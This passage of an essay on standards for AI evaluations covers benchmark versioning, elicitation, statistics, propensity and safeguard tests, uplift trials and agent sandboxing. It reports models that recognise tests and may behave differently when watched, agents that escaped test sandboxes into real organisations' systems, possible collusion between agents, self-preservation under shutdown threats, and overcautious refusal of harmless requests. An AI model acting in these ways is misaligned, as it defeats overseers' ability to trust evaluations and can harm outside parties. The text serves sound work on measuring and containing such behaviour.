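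An evaluation score should be published with a log of changes to the evaluation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the unstated requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Auditors also make mistakes, so *Auditing the Audit* (2026) proposes recording each fault with the results it affected, the scores before and after the repair, and anything still unresolved. One of its own entries describes a fix that was applied to only one of two scoring programs.

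Maintainers should also test a panel of anchor models on both the old and new versions before retiring the old one. The panel should span weak and strong models from several developers and include open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Costa's estimates suggest that 20 to 30 models are needed to link the versions precisely. Testing that many costs little on a multiple-choice test but a lot on tasks that take many hours, where maintainers may have to use a smaller panel and report the margin of error honestly.

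The events that trigger a revision should be written down in advance. The SWE-bench cases suggest several: scores that stall, scores that jump, a model that solves a supposedly impossible task, and a reference solution that fails. Another is disagreement between two teams following the same procedure. Outsiders should be able to report these events and get an answer, because the maintainer may have reasons to leave a popular test alone. A company that sells models may also gain from retiring a test on which its rivals do well, a possibility that The Decoder raised about OpenAI's first audit. OpenAI published detailed examples, which let others check its argument regardless of its motives.

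Finally, a version needs an expiry date, after which evaluators cannot use it to support new claims unless someone reviews and renews it. Verified was in use for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, and during that time the company counted it among the evidence for its safety policy. The date should apply to a particular use, because a test that no longer separates the best models can still be good for comparing smaller ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* argues that a benchmark still has value when leading models have nearly mastered it.

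### A taskforce to keep standards current

Paskov and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the EU create a permanent taskforce of vetted independent researchers within one of two bodies that the AI Act established, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts or the Advisory Forum. The taskforce would publish updated evaluation standards, maintain a matching list of risks, approve outside evaluators, and audit evaluations by companies and by the EU's AI Office. They argue that a standard with no means of adapting could even be harmful.

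The strongest part of the proposal is its triggers for revision. Paskov and colleagues suggest a revision every twelve months or after a "qualified alert". The alerts matter because an annual schedule alone would have been too slow for SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the AI Act, a qualified alert is a warning from the scientific panel about a model that may pose a systemic risk. A broken grader might not count, so the taskforce would need a separate channel for reporting faults in the tests themselves.

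It does not set out version numbers, anchor models or expiry dates. Regular publication implies some kind of edition, but not that scores must be reported with their edition or that anyone must link one edition to the next. The taskforce would have much of what it needs to add these rules. Companies would give it access to their models, including others in the same family, and records of the models' benchmark answers, which it could re-score. However, companies would not have to keep old models available for later tests. A panel of anchor models would need either that commitment or a supply of open-weight models.

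Paskov and colleagues also warn that the taskforce might fail to match industry salaries, that its need for consensus might make it slower than the field, and that new procedures could discourage evaluators from trying better methods. Repairing SWE-Bench Pro took 404 hours of engineers' time, which is modest for one benchmark but would add up quickly for a body responsible for dozens. A taskforce could leave repairs to each test's makers and decide only which versions still count as evidence under the AI Act.

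## What must a standard say about designing, running and analysing a test?

A taskforce like the one Paskov and colleagues propose would need a technical text to maintain. For tests that software grades, two good starting points are NIST's voluntary draft, AI 800-2, published in January 2026, and the Network's best-practice document, published that July. The Network's document adds advice for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop. Both documents follow the order in which an evaluator works.

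### Objective, construct and tasks

An evaluator should first write down the purpose of the test, because it affects almost every later choice. The Network gives the example of software that screens job applications. An employer who fears missing good candidates wants to know what share of the strong candidates the software selects. An employer with too many applicants may care more about what share of the selected candidates are strong. Software that does well on one measure can do badly on the other.

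The test of 500 biology questions might be used to find out whether a model stays below the developer's 80% threshold, or whether it knows more biology than a rival model. These purposes call for different prompts and statistics.

The evaluator then defines the construct and explains how the benchmark relates to it. According to the Network, a benchmark may measure the construct directly, be conceptually connected to it, or predict an outcome of interest. The biology questions measure textbook knowledge directly. Their connection to planning an experiment is conceptual, so the evaluator needs support from people who know how laboratory work goes wrong. To claim that the score predicts useful help in a laboratory, the evaluator would need evidence that people work better with higher-scoring models.

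Most third-party evaluators will use benchmarks that other people built. The Network advises them to read the questions where possible, check that they are varied, and look for others' published results on the same benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty also has to suit the purpose of the test. If the leading models all score about 97% on 200 questions, each misses about six, and their ranking depends on those few misses, some of which may be due to wrong reference answers.

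According to DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), an article on a Swiss cybersecurity site, NIST's draft also recommends "canary strings", which are unique sequences of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the files in training. But the check can't rule out contamination, because a model that fails to reproduce the string may still have seen the questions somewhere else.

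### The same conditions or the best conditions

A test's protocol is its full procedure, including the prompts, model settings and scoring. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study AI agent reliability, lists comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation among the draft's design principles. Comparability and performance optimisation often conflict.

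Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same plain prompt, and they score 70% and 76%. The evaluator then spends a week improving the prompt for each model and gets 81% and 79%. The new scores are probably closer to what the models can do, but they also depend on how good a prompt the evaluator happened to find for each.

The Network deals with this by separating how a model generates its answers from how the evaluator scores them. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders for every model, so that the scores are comparable. How far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. For the biology test, this could give the following rules.

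| Claim | Prompts and settings | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Model X answers this prompt better than model Y | Identical | Identical |
| X can do more than Y with equal help | Tuned for each model, with equal time and computing budgets | Identical |
| X cannot reach 80% | The best the evaluator can find for X | Fixed before the final run |

Equal budgets prevent an evaluator from spending a month on one model and an afternoon on another, but they don't remove the effect of the evaluator's skill.

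Some choices affect both generation and scoring, such as the number of attempts when a model gets five tries at a question and passes if any of them is right. Requiring the model to reply with a single letter makes grading easier but stops the model from reasoning in its answer. An evaluator can avoid this by letting the model answer freely and extracting the final choice in a separate step.

Using the same grader for everyone also doesn't guarantee fairness, since a language model acting as judge may prefer one model's style.

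The protocol should resemble ordinary use as far as practical, but realistic tests usually cost more. The Network leaves open whether running a cheaper version that uses less computing counts as good practice. This matters most to small evaluators, who may have no other way to run the test.

### How much elicitation is enough?

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, through better prompts, tools, computing budgets or training. It works by trial and error, so evaluators can easily fool themselves. The Network considers it one of the most common and consequential mistakes to tune a protocol on the same questions that produce the final score.

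For example, suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 200 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 70% with every prompt. If the results were independent, the highest-scoring prompt would score about 76% on average, by luck. The real inflation would be smaller, because a question that is hard with one prompt is usually hard with the others, but the evaluator would still report an improvement that did not exist.

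The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- **Exploratory set:** two to five questions for trying things out by hand.
- **Tuning set:** typically 70–80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings.
- **Evaluation set:** typically 20–30%, which the evaluator does not look at until tuning is complete.

These proportions are a rule of thumb, and following them can make the final score less precise. If the biology test kept only 100 of its 500 questions for the final score, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, compared with four if all 500 counted. The Network notes that large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning. Reserving 200 questions for the final score would leave 300 for exploration and tuning and reduce the margin to about six points.

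The evaluator must also decide when to stop. DCOD reports that NIST's draft gives an example budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) Such a limit makes comparisons fairer, but failure within it is weak evidence that a model cannot do something. The Network cites AISI work on cyber tasks in which success rates were higher with larger budgets.

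A budget for the biology test could cover both the evaluator's work and the model's:

- 60 hours of work on each model by people with experience of elicitation.
- Up to 30 combinations of prompts and settings, with a record of every one.
- A fixed number of tokens per attempt and attempts per question, at the highest reasoning effort.
- A decision on whether to turn off safeguards or fine-tune the model.
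- A rule to keep doubling the token budget until a doubling adds less than two points on the tuning set.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has established how much effort is enough. The stopping rule is weak because a score may level off with one harness and then rise sharply with another, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did when OpenAI changed two settings on ARC-AGI-3.

METR's 2024 guidelines on capability elicitation offer another way to judge whether the effort was sufficient, by dividing failures into spurious and real ones. A spurious failure has a cause that modest further work could probably fix, such as a refusal or a badly formatted command. A real failure shows that the model lacks the ability, for example because it cannot work out a sound plan.

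Suppose a model gets 140 of the 200 final questions right. The evaluator reads the 60 wrong answers and judges 15 of them spurious. If better elicitation would have corrected all 15, the model would have scored 77.5% instead of 70%. Given the margin of error, the evaluator could no longer confidently place the model below the 80% threshold.

Deciding whether a failure is spurious takes judgement, because a model that refuses a question might not have known the answer anyway. How to count spurious failures depends on the claim being tested. Someone trying to rule out a dangerous capability should count them as possible successes, while someone measuring how well a product works should usually count them as failures, because customers will encounter them too.

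### Grading and debugging

When no program can check an answer, evaluators often use a language model as the judge. The Network wants them to compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. They can also use that sample to correct the score, a technique called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge passes 74% of the model's 200 answers. People grade a random 50 of the 200 and pass 36, while the judge passed 38 of the same 50. The judge's pass rate on the sample was four points higher than the human one, so the corrected score is 70%. With only 50 human grades, the correction is uncertain by several points, and the final margin of error should include that uncertainty.

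A score also depends on how the evaluator combines repeated attempts. The Princeton researchers point out that an agent with 70% accuracy might fail on the same tasks every time or on different ones in each run. At one extreme, a steady model always solves the same 140 of 200 tasks; at the other, an erratic model has a 70% chance of solving each one.

| Measure, with five attempts per task | Steady model | Erratic model |
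|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 70% | 99.8% |
| Tasks solved every time | 70% | 17% |

An attacker who can recognise a correct result may need only one success, so the second row matters more for misuse. A company that wants to automate its refunds should care about the third row. The company can also deal with the steady model's failures by not giving it the tasks it cannot do, whereas the erratic model might fail on any task.

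The Princeton researchers tested 14 models, running each task five times. They found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability had improved only slightly. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The results are preliminary and come from a limited set of benchmarks, but the table shows why a single run cannot measure reliability.

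Debugging should continue throughout the test. The Network recommends starting with small runs, then reading transcripts, especially of failures and odd results. This could introduce a bias, because evaluators who look mainly at failures will correct more faults that lower the score than faults that raise it. A standard should therefore also require evaluators to read a random sample of successes, where cheating is more likely to show up. If they fix a grader, they should apply the fix to every model.

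The model itself may also be faulty. A company that runs it may have compressed it to save money, or an evaluator may have set it up incorrectly. The Network suggests using the exploratory set to check that results are broadly in line with published scores. That set may have only five questions, which is too few to reveal anything except gross faults. If a fault cut a model's expected score from 90% to 75%, the model would still get at least four of the five right 63% of the time. The tuning set would be a much better check.

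Faulty answer keys distort some measures more than others. The Princeton researchers also tested whether agents could predict their own failures. An agent that solves a task and is confident in its answer will look overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers used only τ-bench tasks without known grading errors, the agents' predictions scored better in nearly every case.

### Accuracy on these questions or on questions like them

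A score of 70% can mean two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included.

The distinction changes the margin of error. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator also has to allow for the luck of which questions ended up in the test. With *n* unrelated questions and *k* attempts at each, the variances are:

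Benchmark accuracy: *W* / (*kn*)

Generalized accuracy: (*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*

*B* measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and *W* measures how much its results vary on the same question. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

For the steady model, *W* is zero. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, but its generalized accuracy has a margin of about six points however often the evaluator repeats the questions. For the erratic model, *B* is zero, and making five attempts per question reduces both margins from about six points to three. An evaluator therefore needs to know where the variation comes from before deciding whether to add more questions or more attempts.

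Keller and colleagues estimate this with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but not in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *c* − *d*

Here *P* is the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly, *c* is the AI model's capability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The statistical model treats the difficulties as a random sample from a larger range. Analysing many AI models together shows which questions are hard for all of them. Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but usually had narrower margins of error.

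It also gives information that an average does not. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on both. On word problems about small tables, their results varied more between questions, while on problems about whether an argument is logically valid, they varied more between attempts at the same question. An evaluator with money left should probably spend it on more questions for the tables and more attempts for the logic problems.

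The difficulty estimates can also expose faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for AI models. Different questions may be hard for people and for AI models, or the writers' ratings may be wrong.

The narrower margins depend on assumptions, such as that one number can describe an AI model's capability. That assumption fails if the model is excellent at chemistry and poor at physics. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, but a badly chosen statistical model could give a precise answer that is wrong. Generalized accuracy also applies only to similar questions, not to practical laboratory work.

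### Is 76% better than 70%?

Suppose the model answers 140 of the 200 final biology questions correctly, with one attempt at each. If the questions are unrelated, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032

This gives a margin of 1.96 × 3.2, or about six points. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model's generalized accuracy is between 64% and 76%.

Now suppose the questions come in 40 groups of five, and each group concerns the same experiment. A model that misunderstands the experiment will probably get several of them wrong, so the five answers provide less information than five unrelated ones would. If the correlation between answers in a group is 0.3, the variance increases by a factor of

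1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

The margin grows by a factor of the square root of 2.2, from about six points to about nine. The test's 200 questions are only as informative as 91 unrelated ones. The interval now runs from about 61% to 79%, so it barely excludes the developer's 80% threshold.

A rival model scores 76%, or 152 out of 200. If the evaluator ignores the groups and treats the two scores as independent, the rival leads by six points, with a margin of error of about nine. The rival could be anywhere from almost three points worse to almost 15 points better. Allowing for the groups widens the margin to about 13 points.

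However, both models answered the same questions, and the evaluator can use that. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help to separate them. Suppose the rival alone answers 20 questions correctly, and the first model alone answers eight. The standard error of the difference is then

√((28/200 − 0.06²) / 200) = 0.026

The margin falls to about five points, so the difference lies between roughly one and 11 points and the rival appears to be better. If the models disagreed on 60 questions, with the rival ahead by 36 to 24, the margin would be about 7.5 points and the evaluator could not tell which model was better. The two scores would be the same in both cases, so a reader who has only the scores can't do this calculation.

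The groups still matter when two models are compared item by item. This comparison removes much of the difficulty that the models share, so the differences within a group may be less correlated than the scores. But in the case with 28 disagreements, a correlation above about 0.09 between those differences would make the result inconclusive again. The evaluator should estimate that correlation from the results rather than assume it is zero.

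Doing these calculations before the test saves work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points, an evaluator needs about 860 unrelated questions if they ignore the pairing, or about 300 if they compare the models item by item and the models disagree as rarely as in the first case. The Network recommends this kind of power analysis for choosing the number of questions.

Evaluators who make many comparisons also need to correct for the number they make, because about one in 20 comparisons between equally good models will look significant by chance. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, applied this correction to its main tests and labelled the rest as exploratory. It also used a mixed-effects model to account for repeated answers to the same prompt.

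### What to require and what to justify

A provision can be a requirement if it is right for nearly every automated evaluation and an outsider can check that the evaluator followed it. Where the best choice depends on the evaluation's purpose, or is not yet known, a standard can only require evaluators to explain their choice. On that basis, the provisions divide roughly as follows.

| Stage | Requirement now | Choice to justify |
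|---|---|---|
| Objective and construct | Write both down before testing | Why the result would support the claim |
| Tasks | Check reference answers and try an agent that does nothing | Coverage, difficulty and number of questions |
| Protocol | Score every model in the same way and record all settings | Identical or individually tuned prompts |
| Elicitation | Keep tuning and final questions separate, and record everything tried | The budget and the stopping rule |
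| Grading | Compare an AI judge with people on a random sample | The choice of judge and how to combine attempts |
| Debugging | Read some successes as well as failures, and apply fixes to every model | Which parts to run again |
| Analysis | Say which accuracy the score estimates, allow for related questions, and compare models item by item | The statistical model |

Repeated runs belong partly in each column. Requiring five attempts at every task would be cheap for a multiple-choice test but could be unaffordable for tasks that take many hours. A standard could instead require repeated attempts on at least a random sample of tasks, to show how much the results vary, and let evaluators choose the number of attempts and justify it.

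A standard needs to enforce the duty to justify, or evaluators will write the same vague paragraph every time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should require developers to identify and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations. These assumptions include that the developer has considered all the important threats, that the test tasks are good proxies for the dangerous activity, and that elicitation was adequate. They think developers cannot currently justify many such assumptions well.

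They also propose stopping development if the justification is inadequate, just as if the test reveals an unacceptable danger. If they are right about the state of the science, this rule could stop much development, and someone would have to decide what counts as adequate. A technical standard can require that assumptions be declared and justified without settling that question, and let regulators decide the consequences.

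A useful declaration would be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. For the biology test, the developer could declare that a skilled outside team with another month would not raise the score by more than five points. A regulator would learn almost nothing from "we used appropriate elicitation". The developer would support its claim with the record of what it tried and the number of spurious failures that remained. A regulator who doubted the claim could give an outside team a month with the model and a fresh set of questions.

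## What must a standard add for safety evaluations?

The rules for automated tests work best when each question has a right answer and the model is trying to find it. Many safety evaluations instead measure things like how often an agent ignores its instructions or how long a safeguard holds against a determined attacker. The 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes agent tests, propensity tests, safeguard tests, uplift studies and assessments that need expert judges, along with advice on how to interpret results.

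The document's narrow scope is reasonable because the Network wrote it for new third-party evaluators, who will probably begin with automated tests. The Network says many of the same practices apply to agents, and it may cover the other areas later. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will pay particular attention to agents next.

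### Propensity depends on the situation

A model might never delete a customer's files when its work is going well, but do so fairly often when it has a deadline and no other way to finish. Its propensity to delete files therefore depends on the context. *PropensityBench* (2025) calculates a separate score for each context, varying the pressure on the model and whether the names of harmful tools reveal the danger or sound harmless. The default score comes from tests with maximum pressure and revealing names, and another comes from tests with no pressure. A developer could make the same model look reckless or safe by choosing only one of these scores to publish.

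A higher score isn't always better or worse. A cautious model refuses dangerous requests, but an overcautious one also refuses harmless ones. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that a model is likely to succeed at a task when its propensity falls within an "ideal band", whose lower and upper limits differ between tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes how they prompted models towards levels from −3 to +3 on a propensity and estimated each model's level from its answers.

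These instruments are very new. *A Battery* offers its test items as support for future research, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of one AI model, contains only one propensity test, on honesty, and calls it "an initial step". A standard can't yet prescribe the best test of honesty or caution, but it can require evaluators to define the range of situations their claim covers, including the users, tools, instructions and pressures, and to explain how they sampled from that range. For a customer-service agent, evaluators might draw most cases from real requests and report a smaller set of high-pressure cases separately.

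In *Propensity Inference* (2026), researchers studying unsanctioned behaviour typically saw none in the first versions of their tests, so they changed the tests to bring it out. Changing tests this way can lead to circular reasoning. Suppose evaluators threaten a model with shutdown, see no bad behaviour, and adjust the other details until some appears. If they then remove the threat and the behaviour becomes rarer, they might conclude that the model is trying to preserve itself. But they chose those details because they produced bad behaviour alongside the threat, so almost any change would probably have reduced it.

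The researchers reduced this problem by trying each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models. A standard could require the same, and also require evaluators to design the situations using one set of cases and measure the behaviour on another.

### What a clean result can show

An evaluator who sees no failures in 100 independent trials can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. The upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*, so Apollo Research's example of a guarantee, a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, would take about 30,000 such trials. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

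A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high, because an agent that performs a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

The trials also have to be independent and representative of the use that the claim covers. To save effort, an evaluator might write 300 situations and run each one 100 times. If each situation either always or never causes a failure, the repeats add nothing, and the evaluator has only 300 useful trials. These can only support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

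Repeating prompts helps evaluators find those that only occasionally produce unsafe answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested 5,694 prompts on two small open models, first five times each and then 150 times each. The overall rate of unsafe answers hardly changed, rising from 7.50% to 7.54% for one model and staying at 0.63% for the other, but the longer runs revealed many more prompts that could produce an unsafe answer. A prompt with a 1% chance of failing will pass all five attempts 95% of the time, but all 150 only 22% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report the number of situations and the number of repeats separately, because situations matter more for measuring the overall rate and repeats matter more for finding rare failures.

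Other industries set safety targets that testing alone cannot confirm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming this through flight tests alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. Safety engineers also analyse how a system could fail. The US nuclear regulator, for example, models thousands of possible reactor failures. Nobody has a comparable list of possible failures for a large language model.

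### When the model recognises the test

Even 30,000 clean trials say little if the model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at a rate *p* in ordinary use. Its expected failure rate in testing is

(1 − *a*)*p*

If *a* is 90%, the 30,000 clean trials support only a claim of "below 1 in 1,000". If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use. Running more trials of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the evaluator doesn't know *a*.

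*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use by showing them a total of 746 transcripts and asking whether each came from an evaluation. It reports the results as an AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, though on a different set of transcripts.

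The method has some weaknesses. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that all six models tested rated conversations written by one Claude model as the most lifelike, so the score depends partly on which AI wrote the "real" examples. The choice of questions can also lower a model's score by up to 0.08. More fundamentally, asking a model whether it is in a test doesn't show whether it would have considered this unprompted, and it might not answer honestly.

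Evaluators can instead look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, but the frequency of such remarks varies widely. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one kind of test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few such remarks, but cautioned that models may be aware of being tested without mentioning it.

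*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) supports that caution. It reports that the internal activity of six open models could be used to tell test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal was almost unrelated to what the model wrote. The signal may partly reflect ordinary differences between benchmark questions and chat, so it doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested. But the results do mean that an answer with no sign of awareness is weak evidence that the model didn't know.

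It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies with conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models acted covertly. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that the size and direction of the effect differed between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues (2026), who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. So a model that scores 0.89 on EvalDetectBench may still behave in tests much as it does with users.

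A standard should let evaluators report that a safety evaluation was inconclusive, rather than force them to choose between a pass and a fail. Heidari and colleagues describe one third-party evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting how easily models can recognise a test alongside its safety results. A standard could also require evaluators to rerun a sample of cases in a more natural form, for example by adapting real conversations. If the failure rate rises when the cases are harder to recognise, the original rate is too low. If it stays the same, the evaluator has some reassurance, although the model may have recognised the new versions too. Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity so that it acts as if it were talking to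 real users, but this requires access that many outside evaluators don't have.

### Safeguard tests need a defined attacker

The result of a safeguard test depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard, and attackers can change tactics. If a developer blocks all 500 harmful requests on a fixed list, an attacker can write one that isn't on the list. The Network notes that evaluators can automate some of this testing, such as checking whether a model refuses known harmful requests. These checks can show whether an update has broken an old safeguard, but not how well the safeguard resists new attacks.

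The average can also mislead. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That person can then share the method with others, who are much more likely to get through.

A standard for safeguard tests should require evaluators to describe the attacker: the testers' skills, how many hours and attempts they had, what they knew about the safeguard, and whether they could fine-tune the model. Testers should be free to adapt their attacks, and should report how long the first success took and how many kinds of harmful request that attack worked on. These details help readers judge how far a result applies. If three specialists found no general method in 40 hours, for example, that is weak evidence that a larger team would find none in a month.

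Evaluators also need to test the whole system that people will use, because many safeguards, such as programs that block dangerous answers, are separate from the model. A developer who fixes a weakness should have the system retested with new attacks, since blocking the reported attack is much easier than removing the underlying weakness. When anyone can download the model, the test has to include attackers who remove the safeguards altogether, which Meta's test of Llama 3 did not.

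### What a trial with 153 novices could not settle

An uplift study measures a difference between groups of people, so it needs the methods of a clinical trial. The largest public study of laboratory work so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

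| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence, which was the main outcome. The estimated success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with AI either cutting novices' chances by about three quarters or more than doubling them. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, which suggests a smaller benefit.

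**Sample size.** The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the work proved much harder than they expected. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With a 6.6% success rate in the comparison group, raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 630 people, using a one-sided test for benefit, as in the trial.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that new claims about AI's effects meet a significance threshold of *P* < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, this would raise the number to roughly 1,200. The stricter threshold makes sense when a company claims its product helps people work, because it guards against false claims of benefit. But when the study tests for a dangerous capability, it could make real uplift easier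 to miss.

To show that uplift is small, an evaluator should decide in advance how much uplift would be too much, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, the trial's main result would have failed this check. A standard should require this calculation before the trial, based on a pilot large enough to estimate how often people succeed without AI.

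*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this approach. After trial runs with volunteers, its researchers concluded that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's work, and that seeking statistical power doesn't make sense. They argue that nobody currently needs a single yes or no from these studies. Description is valuable, as when Hong and colleagues learned from their records that the models often gave novices wrong genetic sequences, and that both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. But a company whose threshold refers to uplift also needs some estimate of its size, and a study can collect both kinds of evidence.

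A standard should require a comparison that stays the same from one release to the next, even if the evaluator adds a newer one. Comparing people who use a new model with people who have only the internet shows how much AI helps in total, while comparing them with people who use last year's models shows how much the new model adds. The second difference is usually smaller, and a developer could use it to justify a series of releases that each seem harmless. If each of five models raises the success rate by 20% over the one before, the total increase is about 150%. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that many capability thresholds don't specify whether the people in the comparison group already have AI, so two evaluators could apply the same threshold and disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

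The two groups should also have equally good equipment and instructions, and evaluators should check that the comparison group isn't secretly using AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices they supplied, but four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using them. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions.

**The age of the model.** *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version for the whole study. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as they came out, including Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. This kept the tools current, but the results don't measure any single model. Fixing the version gives a clearer answer about one model, but that model may be out of date by the time the results are published. This trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. One of the researchers wrote in a post for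 METR (2026) that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles.

A standard can't make people learn cell culture faster, but it can limit how long evaluators rely on a trial's result. Evaluators should report the trial's models and dates, and give the same quick tests to those models and to later ones. If a later model does much better on the tests, they should stop treating the old trial as evidence that the later model's uplift is small. Hong and colleagues say their findings may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from leading models.

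### Tests of agents can harm outsiders

An agent that can run commands may affect computers unrelated to the test. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached the systems of real organisations. Evaluators run agents in closed environments called sandboxes, but the Network's document leaves sandbox design to other guidance.

Evaluation awareness adds to the danger. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has detected that its actions there have no consequences. If the sandbox then fails, the model may do real damage while still acting as if it were in a simulation.

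A standard should therefore require evaluators to show that the isolation works before they start. They should block outside connections by default, keep real passwords and customer data out of the environment, and have someone try to break out of it. They should repeat this check whenever they change the setup, because a small configuration mistake can break the isolation even in a well-designed setup.

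Strict isolation makes the test less realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that some problems with agents may appear only in real use, and a closed environment may be easier for a model to recognise. When an agent could do serious harm outside the test environment, evaluators should put containment first and report what the simulation left out. A lower-risk agent, such as one that books restaurant tables, could reasonably have access to a few approved websites.

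Isolation can fail, so evaluators also need to monitor agents while they run, when an accident can still be stopped, rather than only read the records afterward to explain it. A monitoring program should halt the test automatically if an agent contacts an unapproved system, and a person with the authority to stop all related runs should be available throughout. Evaluators should monitor agents as groups as well as individually. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some researchers worry about collusion between agents, though there is little evidence on it so far.

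If an agent escapes its test environment, the evaluator should stop every test that uses the same setup, preserve the records and promptly tell the affected organisation. It should then tell the developer and other evaluators who use the same software, since their setups may have the same fault. The standard should set a deadline in hours for these reports and cover near misses too. Evaluators may fear losing work if they admit a mistake, so regulators and clients should treat those who report an incident promptly more leniently than those who conceal one.

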